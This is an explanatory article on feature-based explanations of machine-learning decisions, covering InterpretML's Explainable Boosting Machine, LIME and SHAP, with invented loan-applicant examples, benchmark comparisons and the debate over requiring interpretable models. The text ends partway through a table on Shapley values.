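# Feature-based explanations of model decisions: InterpretML, LIME, SHAP and the people who use them

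## What is a feature-based explanation?

A feature-based explanation accounts for a machine-learning model's output by listing the inputs the model received, such as a patient's age or a borrower's debt, and giving each a number for how much it counted. It belongs to explainable AI, a field that also includes explanations by rule or by comparison with similar cases. Feature-based explanations are already routine in finance. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms, found that 81% of the firms using AI used some explainability method. The most common methods were rankings of feature importance, at 72%, and Shapley values, which divide a single prediction among its inputs, at 64%. Yet 46% of the firms using or planning to use AI reported only a partial understanding of the AI they had, largely because they had bought some of it from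 other companies.

### A model, its features and a prediction

A bank deciding whether to make a loan has records of past borrowers' income, debt and late payments, and of whether they repaid. A learning program uses these records to find a formula that estimates the risk of default (failure to repay) from income, debt and late payments. This formula is the trained model. Income, debt and late payments are the model's features, and its output for a new person is a prediction. The bank's staff don't write the formula by hand, so it may well contain things they don't expect.

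Now suppose that an applicant earns $45,000 a year, owes $30,000 and has made three late payments in the past two years. The model returns a score of 0.4. (The figures for this applicant are invented.) The score is not a probability. Like many classifiers, the model works in log-odds: if p is the probability of default, the odds are p/(1−p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. To turn a score s back into a probability, one computes

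p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)).

For s = 0.4, e^(−0.4) is about 0.67, so p is 1/1.67, or about 60%. A score of zero gives a probability of 50%, and a negative score gives a lower one.

Log-odds are convenient because a model can add up any number of terms without producing a probability below 0 or above 1. However, the same step in log-odds can change the probability by different amounts, depending on the starting score. Adding 1.2 to a score of −1.4 raises the probability from 20% to 45%, but adding 1.2 to a score of 2 raises it only from 88% to 96%.

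The bank refuses this applicant because it refuses anyone whose predicted risk exceeds 30%. That cut-off is the bank's policy, not part of the model. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, point out that AI systems in use usually surround a model with business rules like this. An explanation of the score therefore doesn't explain why the bank chose 30%.

### Ways of explaining a model

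A local explanation is about one prediction, such as the 60% for this applicant. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over a whole dataset, for instance how much weight it gives to debt across all the bank's customers. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) call these "prediction-level" and "dataset-level" interpretations in *Interpretable machine learning*.

Some models, called glassbox models, need no separate explanation because a person can read their structure directly. Murdoch and colleagues reproduce one that estimates the risk of stroke within a year for patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. It consists of seven if-then statements, which its developers derived from the records of 12,586 patients. Patients over 60 with paralysis on one side of the body get a risk of 58.9%, and everyone else moves on to the next statement. A doctor can carry out the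 model's entire computation by following the list in order.

Most models in use are harder to read. The most common type in the Bank of England survey, at 32% of all uses, was gradient boosting, which adds together the outputs of many small decision trees. Printing every tree would show the whole model but help almost no one understand it. People therefore treat such a model as a black box, which means they explain it by comparing its inputs with its outputs, whether or not its workings are secret. The explanation is post-hoc, meaning that a separate method computes it after training. LIME and SHAP are the best-known methods of this type. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who developed LIME, treat every model as a black box in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (2016) so that a developer can replace the model and keep the same form of explanation. InterpretML, the open-source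 Microsoft package that Nori, Jenkins and colleagues introduced in *InterpretML* (2019), offers both glassbox models and black-box methods.

Local explanations usually take the form of attributions, the numbers a method gives to features as their shares in one prediction. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, separate this narrow task from interpretability, which they define as the extent to which a human can predict, audit or modify a model's behaviour from its structure alone. To state how much three late payments added to a score, one has to decide what the score would have been without that information. The reference case or data used in place of the missing information is the baseline. Here the baseline is the bank's past applicants, whose average score is −1.4. The applicant's attributions divide up the difference between that average and the applicant's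 score of 0.4.

Faithfulness is how accurately a feature-based explanation describes what the model does. In an example from Martens and colleagues, an explanation cites "employment stability" for a model that never receives employment data. This explanation is unfaithful, but it may still sound convincing to a loan officer. Sarpong and Commey warn against confusing faithfulness with plausibility, which is how well an explanation matches what people expect to see. A method can highlight the evidence an expert would have chosen even when the model relies on something else.

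### How to read the two common charts

The usual chart for a single case has one bar per feature. Bars on one side of zero raised the score, bars on the other side lowered it, and longer bars mean larger attributions. A popular variant, the waterfall plot, places the bars end to end so that they lead from the baseline to the prediction. According to SHAP's *waterfall plot* documentation, the reader starts at the bottom with the average output; red bars then move the score up and blue bars move it down, and grey text beside each bar gives the person's value for that feature. For the loan applicant the steps would be these:

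| Step, from the bottom up | Attribution (log-odds) | Score so far | As a probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average output | | −1.4 | 20% |
| Income, $45,000 | −0.3 | −1.7 | 15% |
| Debt, $30,000 | +0.9 | −0.8 | 31% |
| Late payments, 3 | +1.2 | 0.4 | 60% |

Income counted slightly in the applicant's favour, and late payments counted most against the applicant. Each feature's attribution in log-odds is the same whatever order the features are added in, but the change in probability attributed to it depends on the order. Late payments account for 29 percentage points when added last and 25 when added first.

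Such a chart shows only how each feature affected one prediction. In an example from SHAP's documentation, a model uses census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year in the 1990s. For one person, a capital gain of $2,174 sharply lowers the predicted chance. Investment profits seem an odd sign of a low income, but the chart can't show whether other capital gains have the same effect, because it covers one person and one value. A second plot, covering many people, shows that in this model a small capital gain lowers the predicted chance more than no gain at all. The documentation leaves the reason open and recommends a closer look at the data and more careful training.

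The usual global chart ranks features from most to least important. InterpretML's *Getting Started* guide opens its global explanation with a summary of this kind, from which the user can go on to single features. A common way to compute the ranking is to take a feature's attribution for every person in the dataset, drop the plus or minus sign, and average. Without the sign, the length of a bar doesn't show direction, so a long bar for debt could mean that debt raises the score, lowers it, or does each for different people.

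Averaging also hides features that matter greatly to a few people. Suppose that 1,200 of 1,300 applicants have no late payments and receive an attribution of −0.1 for that, while the other 100 receive +1.2. The average size, ignoring sign, is about 0.18. If debt raises or lowers every applicant's score by 0.5, it ranks far above late payments, even though late payments counted most against the application in the table.

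### What the model used, whether it is right, and what causes the outcome

The applicant's chart shows +1.2 beside late payments. Readers tend to draw three conclusions from a number like that, but it supports only one.

A feature-based explanation is evidence about what the model used, but only as far as the explanation is faithful, and relative to the chosen baseline. Martens and colleagues contrast two questions that a refused applicant might ask, "why did the system deny me credit" and "why am I not credit-worthy". An attribution addresses only the first, since the model may be mistaken about how reliable the applicant actually is with money.

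Judging whether the model is right requires evidence beyond the chart. Murdoch and colleagues distinguish descriptive accuracy, their term for faithfulness, from predictive accuracy, which is how well the model fits the relationships in the data. If the bank's records list disputed bills as late payments, a perfectly faithful chart will display +1.2 for a debt that the applicant never owed. Developers usually check predictive accuracy on cases held back from training, and Murdoch and colleagues add that a good average is not enough when errors fall mainly on one group. A chart can still lead someone who knows the field to suspect a real problem. Murdoch and colleagues reproduce a chart for a "Mr. Z", whom a model rates as likely to be arrested in the future, in which race has the largest bar. The chart lets a reader see the model's use of race and object to it.

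A feature-based explanation does not necessarily show what causes the outcome in the world. Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues demonstrated this in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights* by simulating 10,000 customers of a subscription product. They trained a model to predict who would renew and explained it with SHAP. The model predicted that customers who reported more bugs were more likely to renew. Because the researchers had written the simulation, they knew that reporting a bug had no effect on renewal and that running into one made renewal slightly less likely. Customers who needed the product used it more, so they ran into and reported more bugs, but they renewed anyway. Need was not among the model's features, so bug reports served as a proxy for it. The model also linked discounts to lower renewal because sales staff gave them to customers who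 were unsure about renewing, although the discounts slightly increased renewal.

The model can still be useful for forecasting next year's revenue, because bug reports help predict it. But a manager who used the same chart to decide how to increase renewals would wrongly conclude that adding bugs would help. The loan applicant could make a similar mistake. Late payments may be a symptom of irregular earnings, in which case setting up automatic payments would improve the applicant's record but leave much of the risk unchanged.

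Explanations of glassbox models also describe only the model, even when they are exact. Murdoch and colleagues discuss the lawsuit over race in Harvard admissions. The university's own research office had fitted a logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted features in log-odds. The weight for being Asian and not from a low-income family was −0.418 and statistically significant. When an expert for the university accounted for more variables, the effect of race was no longer significant. Murdoch and colleagues argue that such an analysis can establish an association at best, so it supports neither side's conclusions.

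The confusion is common among specialists too. Sarpong and Commey list causal claims from published applied papers, such as the claim that a feature with a larger attribution matters more for the underlying phenomenon, and find that no standard attribution method supports them without strong extra assumptions. The right way to compute attributions also depends on the user's question. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that a borrower who was refused a loan needs attributions that are true to the bank's model, whereas a biologist looking for genes that affect a cancer drug cares little about any particular model and wants attributions that reflect the correlations in the data. Correlations are not causes, however, and researchers have begun to build separate tools for estimating causal effects. *FADO* (2026) trains a neural network to estimate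 the effect of intervening on each feature, and distinguishes this effect from the feature's usefulness for prediction.

### Who reads the explanations

Official definitions of explainability differ on who the explanation is for. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, quotes US regulators, who define explainability as "how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs". The OECD's definition concerns the people affected, who should get easy-to-understand information about how a system reached its result. A list of attributions comes close to meeting the regulators' definition, which suits an engineer, but the OECD's is much harder to satisfy.

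Data scientists who build a model want to find bugs, choose features and improve the training data. For them, an attribution is one clue among many. If they doubt it, they can inspect the code, run another test or retrain the model.

People affected by a model's decision have none of these options. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, describes their needs as seeking recourse or contesting the decision. A ranked list of a hundred features is of little use for either. Martens and colleagues compare such a list with a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change to the case that would have led to a different decision. For example, the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant's income had been $200 higher. European law also sets requirements for explanations in credit scoring, which Bauer, Gill and colleagues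 (2025) illustrate with two recent decisions of the European Court of Justice.

Domain experts, such as loan officers, doctors and fraud analysts, fall between the two. They are trained in the field of the decision but not in machine learning. Some review a model before an organisation adopts it, while others consult its advice when deciding cases and need to know when to trust it. *Explainable AI, but explainable to whom?* (2021) describes how organisations expect these experts to validate a system and rely on it, although they often lack basic knowledge of AI. They therefore need explanations they can understand that are no less accurate. *Information That Matters* (2024), a study of what people without AI training want to know about automated decisions, argues that current explanations rarely meet the needs of domain experts or of the people affected.

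The domain expert still knows things the data scientist doesn't. An experienced loan officer may know that seasonal workers in the district pay late every winter and catch up every spring, and so may see that +1.2 is too harsh for this applicant. To challenge the model with this knowledge, the officer has to understand that the number is a change in log-odds relative to an average applicant, and that it describes the model rather than the borrower.

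## How does InterpretML's glassbox model work?

The chart for the loan applicant came from a post-hoc method. A bank doesn't need a post-hoc method if its model computes the score by adding up one number per feature, because those numbers can serve as the explanation. InterpretML includes such a model, the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM).

### The package

Nori and colleagues, who released InterpretML in 2019, designed it around four principles. Users should be able to compare methods easily, since the field was young and every method had strengths and weaknesses. The package should use the reference version of each algorithm wherever possible. It should work with other popular tools, such as the Python machine-learning library scikit-learn. Users should also be able to use one component without the rest, for instance to compute a time-consuming explanation on a server without charting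 software.

InterpretML's glassbox models are linear models, rule lists and the EBM. For black-box models, it uses existing libraries for LIME, SHAP and sensitivity analysis. It also draws partial dependence plots, which show how a model's average output changes as one feature varies.

InterpretML's methods share a small set of commands. The command "explain_global" explains the whole model, "explain_local" explains chosen cases, and "show" draws the result as an interactive chart. The example in InterpretML's *Explainable Boosting Machine* guide trains an EBM on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then requests one global explanation and local explanations for five people. Some methods support only one of the two explanation commands. LIME, for example, explains only single predictions, while partial dependence describes only the whole model. The common format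 makes comparison easy, but it also makes a bar from LIME, which is an estimate, look much like a bar from an EBM, which is exact.

Microsoft and outside contributors still develop the package. As of May 2026, the newest version on piwheels' *interpret-core* page was 0.7.8, from March. CRAN's *Package {interpret}* (2026) provides a version for the statistical language R.

### How an EBM learns

An EBM is a generalized additive model, a type that the statisticians Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani introduced in the 1980s. A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight, so every extra dollar of debt changes the score by the same amount. A generalized additive model replaces the weight with a shape function, a curve that can rise steeply, level off or turn down again. The EBM's formula is

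g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

Here E[y] is the expected outcome, which for a loan is the probability of default. The link function g converts it to a scale where terms can be added, in this case log-odds. The intercept β₀ is a starting score, the same for everyone. Each fⱼ is the shape function of one feature, and each fᵢⱼ is an interaction, a term that depends on two features together.

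Training begins with the same prediction for every past borrower. The program works out how far each prediction is from what happened, and fits a very small decision tree to these errors using income alone. The tree might show that borrowers earning under $30,000 defaulted more often than predicted and the others less often. The program adds a small fraction of that correction to the income curve. It then recalculates the errors and repeats the process using debt alone, then late payments alone, before returning to income. This cycle continues for thousands of rounds. InterpretML's *Releases* notes record that in March 2024 the developers raised the default maximum from 5,000 rounds to 25,000 to improve accuracy.

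The fraction, called the learning rate, has to be small. If the first income tree made its full correction at once, the model would attribute patterns to income that debt might explain equally well. With tiny steps, the order of the features hardly matters.

In ordinary gradient boosting, a single tree may split on income, then debt, then late payments, and no simple chart can show the sum of many such trees. In this stage, each of the EBM's trees uses only one feature, so all the income trees add up to one step-shaped curve. The program stores this curve as a table of income ranges and scores, and can then discard the trees.

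The program repeats the whole procedure on different random subsets of the data and averages the resulting curves. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (Liyanage and Thayasivam, 2025) describes this step, called bagging, as fundamental to the EBM's stability. The spread between the curves gives an error band, which is usually wide where there are few borrowers.

Single-feature curves can't represent an effect that depends on a second feature. A debt of $30,000 may be much riskier for someone who earns $20,000 than for someone who earns $100,000. The EBM therefore looks for pairs of features to add, but fitting a full model to every pair would take too long, because 100 features make 4,950 pairs. Lou, Caruana and colleagues introduced a shortcut called FAST in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions* (2013). For each pair, FAST cuts both features at one point, which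 sorts the borrowers into four groups. It then measures how much the error left by the single-feature curves would shrink if each group's predictions were corrected by that group's average error. FAST tries different cuts and ranks the pairs by their best result. The EBM then learns a two-way table for each of the top pairs.

The benefit of interactions varies widely by dataset. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, trained EBMs with and without them on six datasets. Interactions cut the typical error in predicting bike rentals from about 100 to 49, probably because the effect of the hour depends on whether people are going to work. They made almost no difference in predicting income from census data.

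### The loan applicant's score

Suppose that the bank trains an EBM on its records. The finished model consists of an intercept, a table for each of the three features, and a two-way table for income and debt. To score the applicant, the program looks up one entry in each table and adds the entries to the intercept. (These figures, too, are invented.)

| Term | Applicant's value | Contribution (log-odds) | Score so far |
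|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | same for everyone | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Income | $45,000 | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Debt | $30,000 | +0.9 | −0.2 |
| Late payments | 3 | +0.6 | 0.4 |
| Income and debt together | $45,000 and $30,000 | +0.1 | 0.5 |

Log-odds of 0.5 correspond to a probability of default of about 0.62, so the bank again refuses the loan.

This local explanation is exact because it lists every number that the program added to get the score. An auditor with the tables and a calculator would get the same 0.5. InterpretML centres each shape function so that its contributions average zero over the training data, so the +0.6 for three late payments is relative to the average for the bank's past borrowers.

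Because an EBM's explanation is exact, it can also be used to test post-hoc methods. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, trained an EBM to recognise people who had had a heart attack from their answers to a US health survey. They then applied KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that works on any model, and LIME to the EBM as if it were a black box. They compared the resulting feature rankings with the EBM's own, true ranking using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. KernelSHAP scored 0.72 with 25 samples and 0.87 with 500. LIME scored about 0.63 regardless of the number of samples, and its top ten features included only about six of the true top ten. Some of the disagreement may arise because SHAP divides an interaction between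 its two features, while an EBM lists it as a separate term.

The EBM's explanation is exact only for the EBM itself. The bank's black box gave the same applicant a similar risk, 60%, but its chart shows an income of $45,000 lowering the score by 0.3, whereas in the EBM that income raises the score by 0.4. Both charts may be faithful to their models, because two models can learn different rules from the same records and still make similar predictions.

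### How accurate is it?

Nori and colleagues compared the EBM with four other models in 2019. They measured AUROC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case, such as a defaulter, higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

| Dataset (number of cases) | EBM | LightGBM | XGBoost | Random forest | Logistic regression |
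|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease (303) | 0.916 | 0.864 | 0.870 | 0.890 | 0.895 |
| Breast cancer (569) | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.995 |
| Telecom customers leaving (7,043) | 0.851 | 0.835 | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.804 |
| Census income (32,561) | 0.928 | 0.928 | 0.922 | 0.903 | 0.907 |
| Card fraud (284,807) | 0.975 | 0.685 | 0.981 | 0.950 | 0.979 |

LightGBM and XGBoost are gradient-boosting programs, and a random forest averages many large trees. The EBM came first or tied for first on four of the five datasets, but this is weak evidence that it is generally as accurate as the best black boxes. Every model ran with its default settings. That probably explains LightGBM's low score of 0.685 on the fraud data, since XGBoost works similarly and scored 0.981. The EBM's clearest win was on a dataset of only 303 patients. When Liyanage and Thayasivam retrained it on heart-disease data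 in 2025, it scored 0.887, slightly less than logistic regression had scored in 2019.

Larger comparisons are now available. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 types of model on 51 datasets, selected by hand from 1,053. It rated the models by Elo, the chess rating system, in which a model rated 400 points above another is expected to beat it on 91% of datasets. *TabAbax* (2026) reproduces the same benchmark's ranking as of October 2026, after many new models had been added. Ratings depend on which models are included, so the columns for one year should not be compared with those for the other.

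| Model | 2025, default | 2025, tuned and combined | 2026, default | 2026, tuned and combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBM | 1,202 | 1,292 | 1,192 | 1,254 |
| LightGBM | 1,206 | 1,532 | 1,184 | 1,411 |
| XGBoost | 1,229 | 1,446 | 1,209 | 1,359 |
| CatBoost | 1,432 | 1,489 | 1,361 | 1,400 |

With default settings, the EBM performs about as well as LightGBM and XGBoost, much as it did in 2019, but well below CatBoost, another boosting program. Tuning the settings and combining several tuned versions helps LightGBM and XGBoost far more than it helps the EBM. LightGBM's lead over the EBM in the 2025 ranking corresponds to a win on about 80% of datasets, and its lead in October 2026 corresponds to a win on about 71%.

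The most accurate models of 2026 are large neural networks of a newer kind, which are pretrained on many tables and can then make predictions for a new table without the usual training. Kumo-Tabular, the leader in October 2026, had a rating of 1,957, which implies that it would beat the tuned EBM on about 98% of datasets.

Elo is based on wins, regardless of their size. The same ranking also compares each method's error with that of the best method on each dataset. On average, the best method's error was 21% lower than the tuned EBM's, 17% lower than tuned LightGBM's and 4% lower than Kumo-Tabular's. By this measure, an EBM is a little less accurate than boosted trees and considerably less accurate than the best pretrained models.

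On some problems, however, the choice of model hardly affects accuracy. Bin Tareaf and colleagues trained ten models, two of them pretrained networks, to predict heart disease from the answers of 442,067 people. On the main set of 37 features, all ten had an AUROC between 0.8395 and 0.8440, with the EBM at 0.8430 and logistic regression at 0.8405. The researchers had removed two other features, a past diagnosis of angina or coronary disease and a chest scan, because they often follow from heart disease and so reveal the answer. Including them would have raised every model's AUROC by about 0.05. The EBM was also much faster than the pretrained networks. It made predictions for 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while the more accurate of the two networks took 19 minutes.

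The EBM's shortfall elsewhere may be due partly to how it learns its curves, not only to its additive form. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) built a different additive model from splines, smooth curves joined end to end. It ranked in the top third of about 30 models on a benchmark of 300 datasets. They also left a region of cases out of training on 40 datasets, and the model lost less accuracy there than LightGBM did. That would be useful to a bank that starts lending to a new group of customers, but nobody has shown that the EBM's step-shaped curves have the same advantage.

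### Should high-stakes decisions require a glassbox model?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for such a requirement in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2019. She argues that people in fields like medicine and criminal justice should build interpretable models instead of trying to explain black boxes.

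Rudin argues that a separate explanation can't be completely faithful to the model, since if it were, it could replace the model. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and a loan officer can't tell which cases those are. Rudin also disputes the common belief that accuracy requires a black box. When the data are tables of meaningful features, simple models often do about as well as complex ones, and developers who can see how a model works are more likely to notice and fix faults in the data. One of Rudin's examples is a short list of rules about age, sex and past offences that predicts rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts have used. Rudin proposes a possible mandate against deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well.

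Researchers still disagree about whether more interpretable models are less accurate. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Garouani, Mothe and colleagues, 2025) describes one camp that expects accuracy to fall as models become easier to understand and another that considers this rare in practice. In the benchmarks above, the trade-off was negligible in the heart-attack survey but clear across TabArena's 51 datasets.

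*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) defends combining a black box with post-hoc explanations. In its experiments, the black box had an AUROC of 0.917, against 0.900 for an additive model trained directly on the outcomes. Out of every 1,000 pairs of a positive and a negative case, the black box ranked about 17 more correctly. Predictions made from the explanations alone were nearly as accurate as the black box's. So on these datasets, a user could keep the extra accuracy and lose little of what the additive model would have shown. But the test measures how much information an explanation holds, not whether people can understand it. The paper acknowledges that a method could spread this information over forty features, score well and be useless in practice.

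A strict rule also faces practical objections. A firm that has bought a model from another company and can't retrain it can explain it only from the outside. An EBM also needs features that mean something on their own, such as income, rather than single pixels of an X-ray.

*Beyond Additive Decompositions* (2026) observes that glassbox models and post-hoc explanations are more alike than the debate implies, since both describe a prediction as a sum of simple parts. Some relationships don't fit that form. A glassbox model then loses accuracy because it can't learn the relationship, while a post-hoc explanation loses faithfulness because it can't describe what the black box has learned. A reviewer will notice the loss of accuracy more easily, since a test on held-out cases measures it directly and faithfulness has no equally simple test.

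People can also correct a glassbox model by hand, as the developers of a well-known pneumonia model proposed to do after finding a dangerous pattern in it. Bin Tareaf and colleagues tried this on their EBM, which at a single cut-off detected about 89% of the men who had had a heart attack but only 75% of the women. They removed every term that involved sex and adjusted the intercept separately for men and women. This reduced the gap from 13 percentage points to one, averaged over repeated runs. Using separate cut-offs for men and women worked just as well, both for the EBM and for XGBoost. The main advantage of editing is therefore that an auditor can see each change to the model and reverse it.

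Rudin's proposal is most persuasive for problems like the bank's, which have a few meaningful features and serious consequences for the applicant. The bank can train an EBM alongside its black box and compare their accuracy on its own data. If the difference is tiny, the bank has little reason to use the black box.

### Where exact explanations remain ambiguous

Microsoft researchers tested InterpretML with data scientists and found that users can misread even an exact explanation. The EBM also has limits that don't depend on the reader's skill, and correlated features cause several of them.

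Suppose the bank also records late fees, and everyone with three late payments has paid three fees. The model could assign +0.6 to the payments and nothing to the fees, or +0.3 to each, or +0.9 to the payments and −0.3 to the fees. All three give the applicant the same score, so the data can't show which is right. The EBM tends to split the contribution between the two features because it updates them in turn, in small steps. Each feature then looks half as important as a single combined feature would, and a reviewer who reads the ranking from the top may overlook both.

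Correlated features also make it hard to tell whether a model has stopped using sensitive information. Liyanage and Thayasivam tuned an EBM on the census data to make its predictions more equal between men and women. Sex fell from fourth to tenth in the importance ranking, while AUROC fell only from 0.929 to 0.928. However, the census data also include a person's relationship to the household, with values such as "husband" and "wife", so the model may still have used some information about sex through that feature. In the heart-attack study, Bin Tareaf and colleagues deleted the terms involving sex without adjusting the intercepts, and a gap of about four percentage points between men and women remained.

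Interactions create another ambiguity. Suppose the bank adds 0.1 to the income curve across the applicant's income range and subtracts 0.1 from every entry for that range in the income-debt table. Nobody's score changes, but the applicant's chart goes from showing +0.4 for income and +0.1 for the interaction to showing +0.5 for income and nothing for the interaction.

In *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (2019), Lengerich and colleagues propose a standard way to choose among these versions. They require every row and column of an interaction table to average zero, so that the table holds only what the single-feature curves can't express. The algorithm subtracts each row's average from that row and adds it to the matching point on the single-feature curve. It does the same for the columns and repeats the process until every average is zero. The model's predictions stay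 the same. But the averages depend on how much weight each combination of values gets. If each combination is weighted by its number of borrowers, two banks with different customers could get different charts from the same model.

Chang, Tan and colleagues compared several algorithms for fitting additive models in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2021). They found that models with similar accuracy could have quite different shape functions for the same data, and that models relying on only a few features could miss patterns affecting small groups of people. More data can make a single algorithm's curves more stable. When Bin Tareaf and colleagues retrained their EBM on the following year's survey of 430,755 people, the new curves stayed within the error bands of the old ones.

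A reviewer also has to read all the charts. By default, according to Koike, InterpretML adds up to five interactions per feature. For the 13 features of the heart-disease data, that means 13 curves and as many as 65 two-way tables. For a model of who survived the sinking of the *Titanic*, Koike cut the number of interactions to half the number of features and still found there were too many charts to get an overall picture. The curves for age and fare were so jagged that their general trend was hard to see. Koike concludes that practitioners can't meaningfully check such a model against what they know about the field.

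Koike's alternative, BAM, restricts each term to a single smooth hill or valley over two features. A version for the *Titanic* data has three terms. One of them peaks for women in first class, and anyone who knows the history can judge whether that makes sense. A version with 15 terms matched the EBM on the *Titanic* data, but its typical error was about a quarter higher for house prices and a third higher for bike rentals.

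A less drastic remedy is to keep the EBM and rule out curves that make no sense. Since March 2024, InterpretML has let users require during training that a curve only rise or only fall, so a bank can ensure that more late payments never reduce the predicted risk. The developers recommend smoothing out any reversals in a curve after training instead, because if late payments and late fees are closely correlated, a rule imposed on one during training can push the odd pattern into the curve of the other, where a reviewer is less likely to look for it.

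## How do LIME and SHAP explain a black-box model?

An EBM's local explanation lists the numbers the model added to reach its score. Boosted-tree models and neural networks have no such list, so LIME and SHAP construct one. They change parts of the applicant's data, run the model on the altered versions, and infer from the outputs how much each feature counted.

A tiny model is enough to show where the methods differ. Suppose the bank's model uses only income and debt. It gives everyone who earns $50,000 or more a 0.10 risk of default. Among people who earn less, it gives 0.60 to those who owe more than $25,000 and 0.20 to the rest. Half of the bank's past applicants earn less than $50,000, and at every level of income a quarter owe more than $25,000, so the average prediction is 0.20. The applicant who earns $45,000 and owes $30,000 gets 0.60. (All the loan figures are again invented.)

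### LIME: a simple model fitted around one case

LIME stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, reasoned that a short linear model can't imitate a complex model everywhere but may imitate it well enough around a single case. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, describe what the software does by default with a table of numerical data:

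1. It cuts each feature into four ranges that contain equal numbers of people. The applicant's income falls in the range from, say, $35,000 to $50,000, and the debt falls in the range above $25,000.
2. It makes up 5,000 applicants. For each of them it picks one range per feature at random, then a value within that range.
3. It runs the black box on every made-up applicant.
4. It weights each made-up applicant by closeness to the real one. The weight is 1 if the two fall in the same range on every feature, and it shrinks with each feature on which they differ.
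5. It fits a linear model to the weighted predictions. This model has one yes-or-no input per feature, namely whether the made-up applicant is in the same range as the real one. Its coefficients are the attributions.

In symbols, the explanation of a case x is

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ],

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))².

Here f is the black box and g is a candidate from G, the family of simple models that the user allows. Each z is a made-up case, z′ is the same case written as a row of yes-or-no answers, and πₓ(z) is its closeness weight. L is the simple model's weighted squared error. Ω(g) penalizes complexity, and Ribeiro and colleagues use it to rule out any linear model with more than K features. Searching for the best K features would take too long, so they choose them with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and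 then fit the chosen features' coefficients by ordinary least squares.

For the tiny model, these default settings give a starting value of 0.11 and add about 0.15 for "income between $35,000 and $50,000" and 0.22 for "debt above $25,000". The total is 0.48, but the black box predicted 0.60. The high risk arises only when a low income and a high debt occur together, and a sum of two separate terms can't reproduce that. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if a model is highly non-linear even close to the case. They suggest measuring how well the simple model fits the made-up cases and showing the result to the user.

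The user has to choose the number of features to show, the number of samples, the ranges, the measure of distance and the width of the neighbourhood. The width is the hardest to choose, because nothing in the data determines it. With the default width that Garreau and von Luxburg report, a made-up applicant who differs from the real one on every feature still gets about half the weight of one who matches completely, however many features there are. The explanation is therefore less local than its name implies. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) adds that the made-up cases cover the whole dataset, because the software cuts the data into ranges before sampling, so only the weights make the explanation local. With a very large width, Garreau and von Luxburg's formula becomes the average prediction in the applicant's range minus the average in the other three. At certain widths, an attribution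 can cancel out to zero even though the model uses the feature.

Their analysis also supports LIME in some respects. If the black box is linear, the attributions are proportional to its coefficients. A feature the black box never uses gets an attribution of zero, apart from sampling noise. However, the explanation depends only on the ranges that the applicant's values fall into. Two people with incomes of $36,000 and $49,000 get the same explanation if their other ranges match, while someone whose income rises from $49,900 to $50,100 may get a completely different one. Garreau and von Luxburg found that the ranges can also produce misleading artefacts for models built from decision trees.

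LIME can explain a model using inputs other than the model's own features. For text, these yes-or-no inputs are usually whether each word is present, and for images whether each patch is visible, even if the model itself uses long lists of numbers that mean nothing to a reader. The choice of inputs limits what an explanation can express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", which no list of patches can explain. In a companion paper, they use LIME to explain why a neural network rates the sentence "This is not bad." as positive. LIME gives positive weights to both "not" and "bad", although only the combination is positive, so a reader who took the weights separately would conclude that the network treats "bad" as positive on its own.

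### SHAP: dividing a prediction by Shapley's rule

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing what a group earns among its members when a member's contribution can depend on who else is in the group. According to *shapr* (2025), a paper about software for computing these shares, Štrumbelj and Kononenko first used the rule to explain a model's predictions in 2010. In their use, the members are the features, and the amount to divide is the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, named the approach SHAP, for "Shapley additive explanations". They showed that LIME and five other methods explain a prediction as a sum of one number per feature, and that only Shapley's rule satisfies three properties they considered desirable.

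The calculation needs a value v(S) for every set S of features, which is the model's expected prediction if one knows only the features in S. For the applicant, these values are:

- Neither feature known: 0.20, the average prediction.
- Only income known: 0.30. A quarter of people owe more than $25,000 and would get 0.60 at this income, and the rest would get 0.20.
- Only debt known: 0.35. Half of people have a low income and would get 0.60 with this debt, and the other half would get 0.10.
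- Both known: 0.60.

The contribution of income depends on whether one learns it before or after debt, so Shapley's rule averages over the possible orders.

| Order | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|
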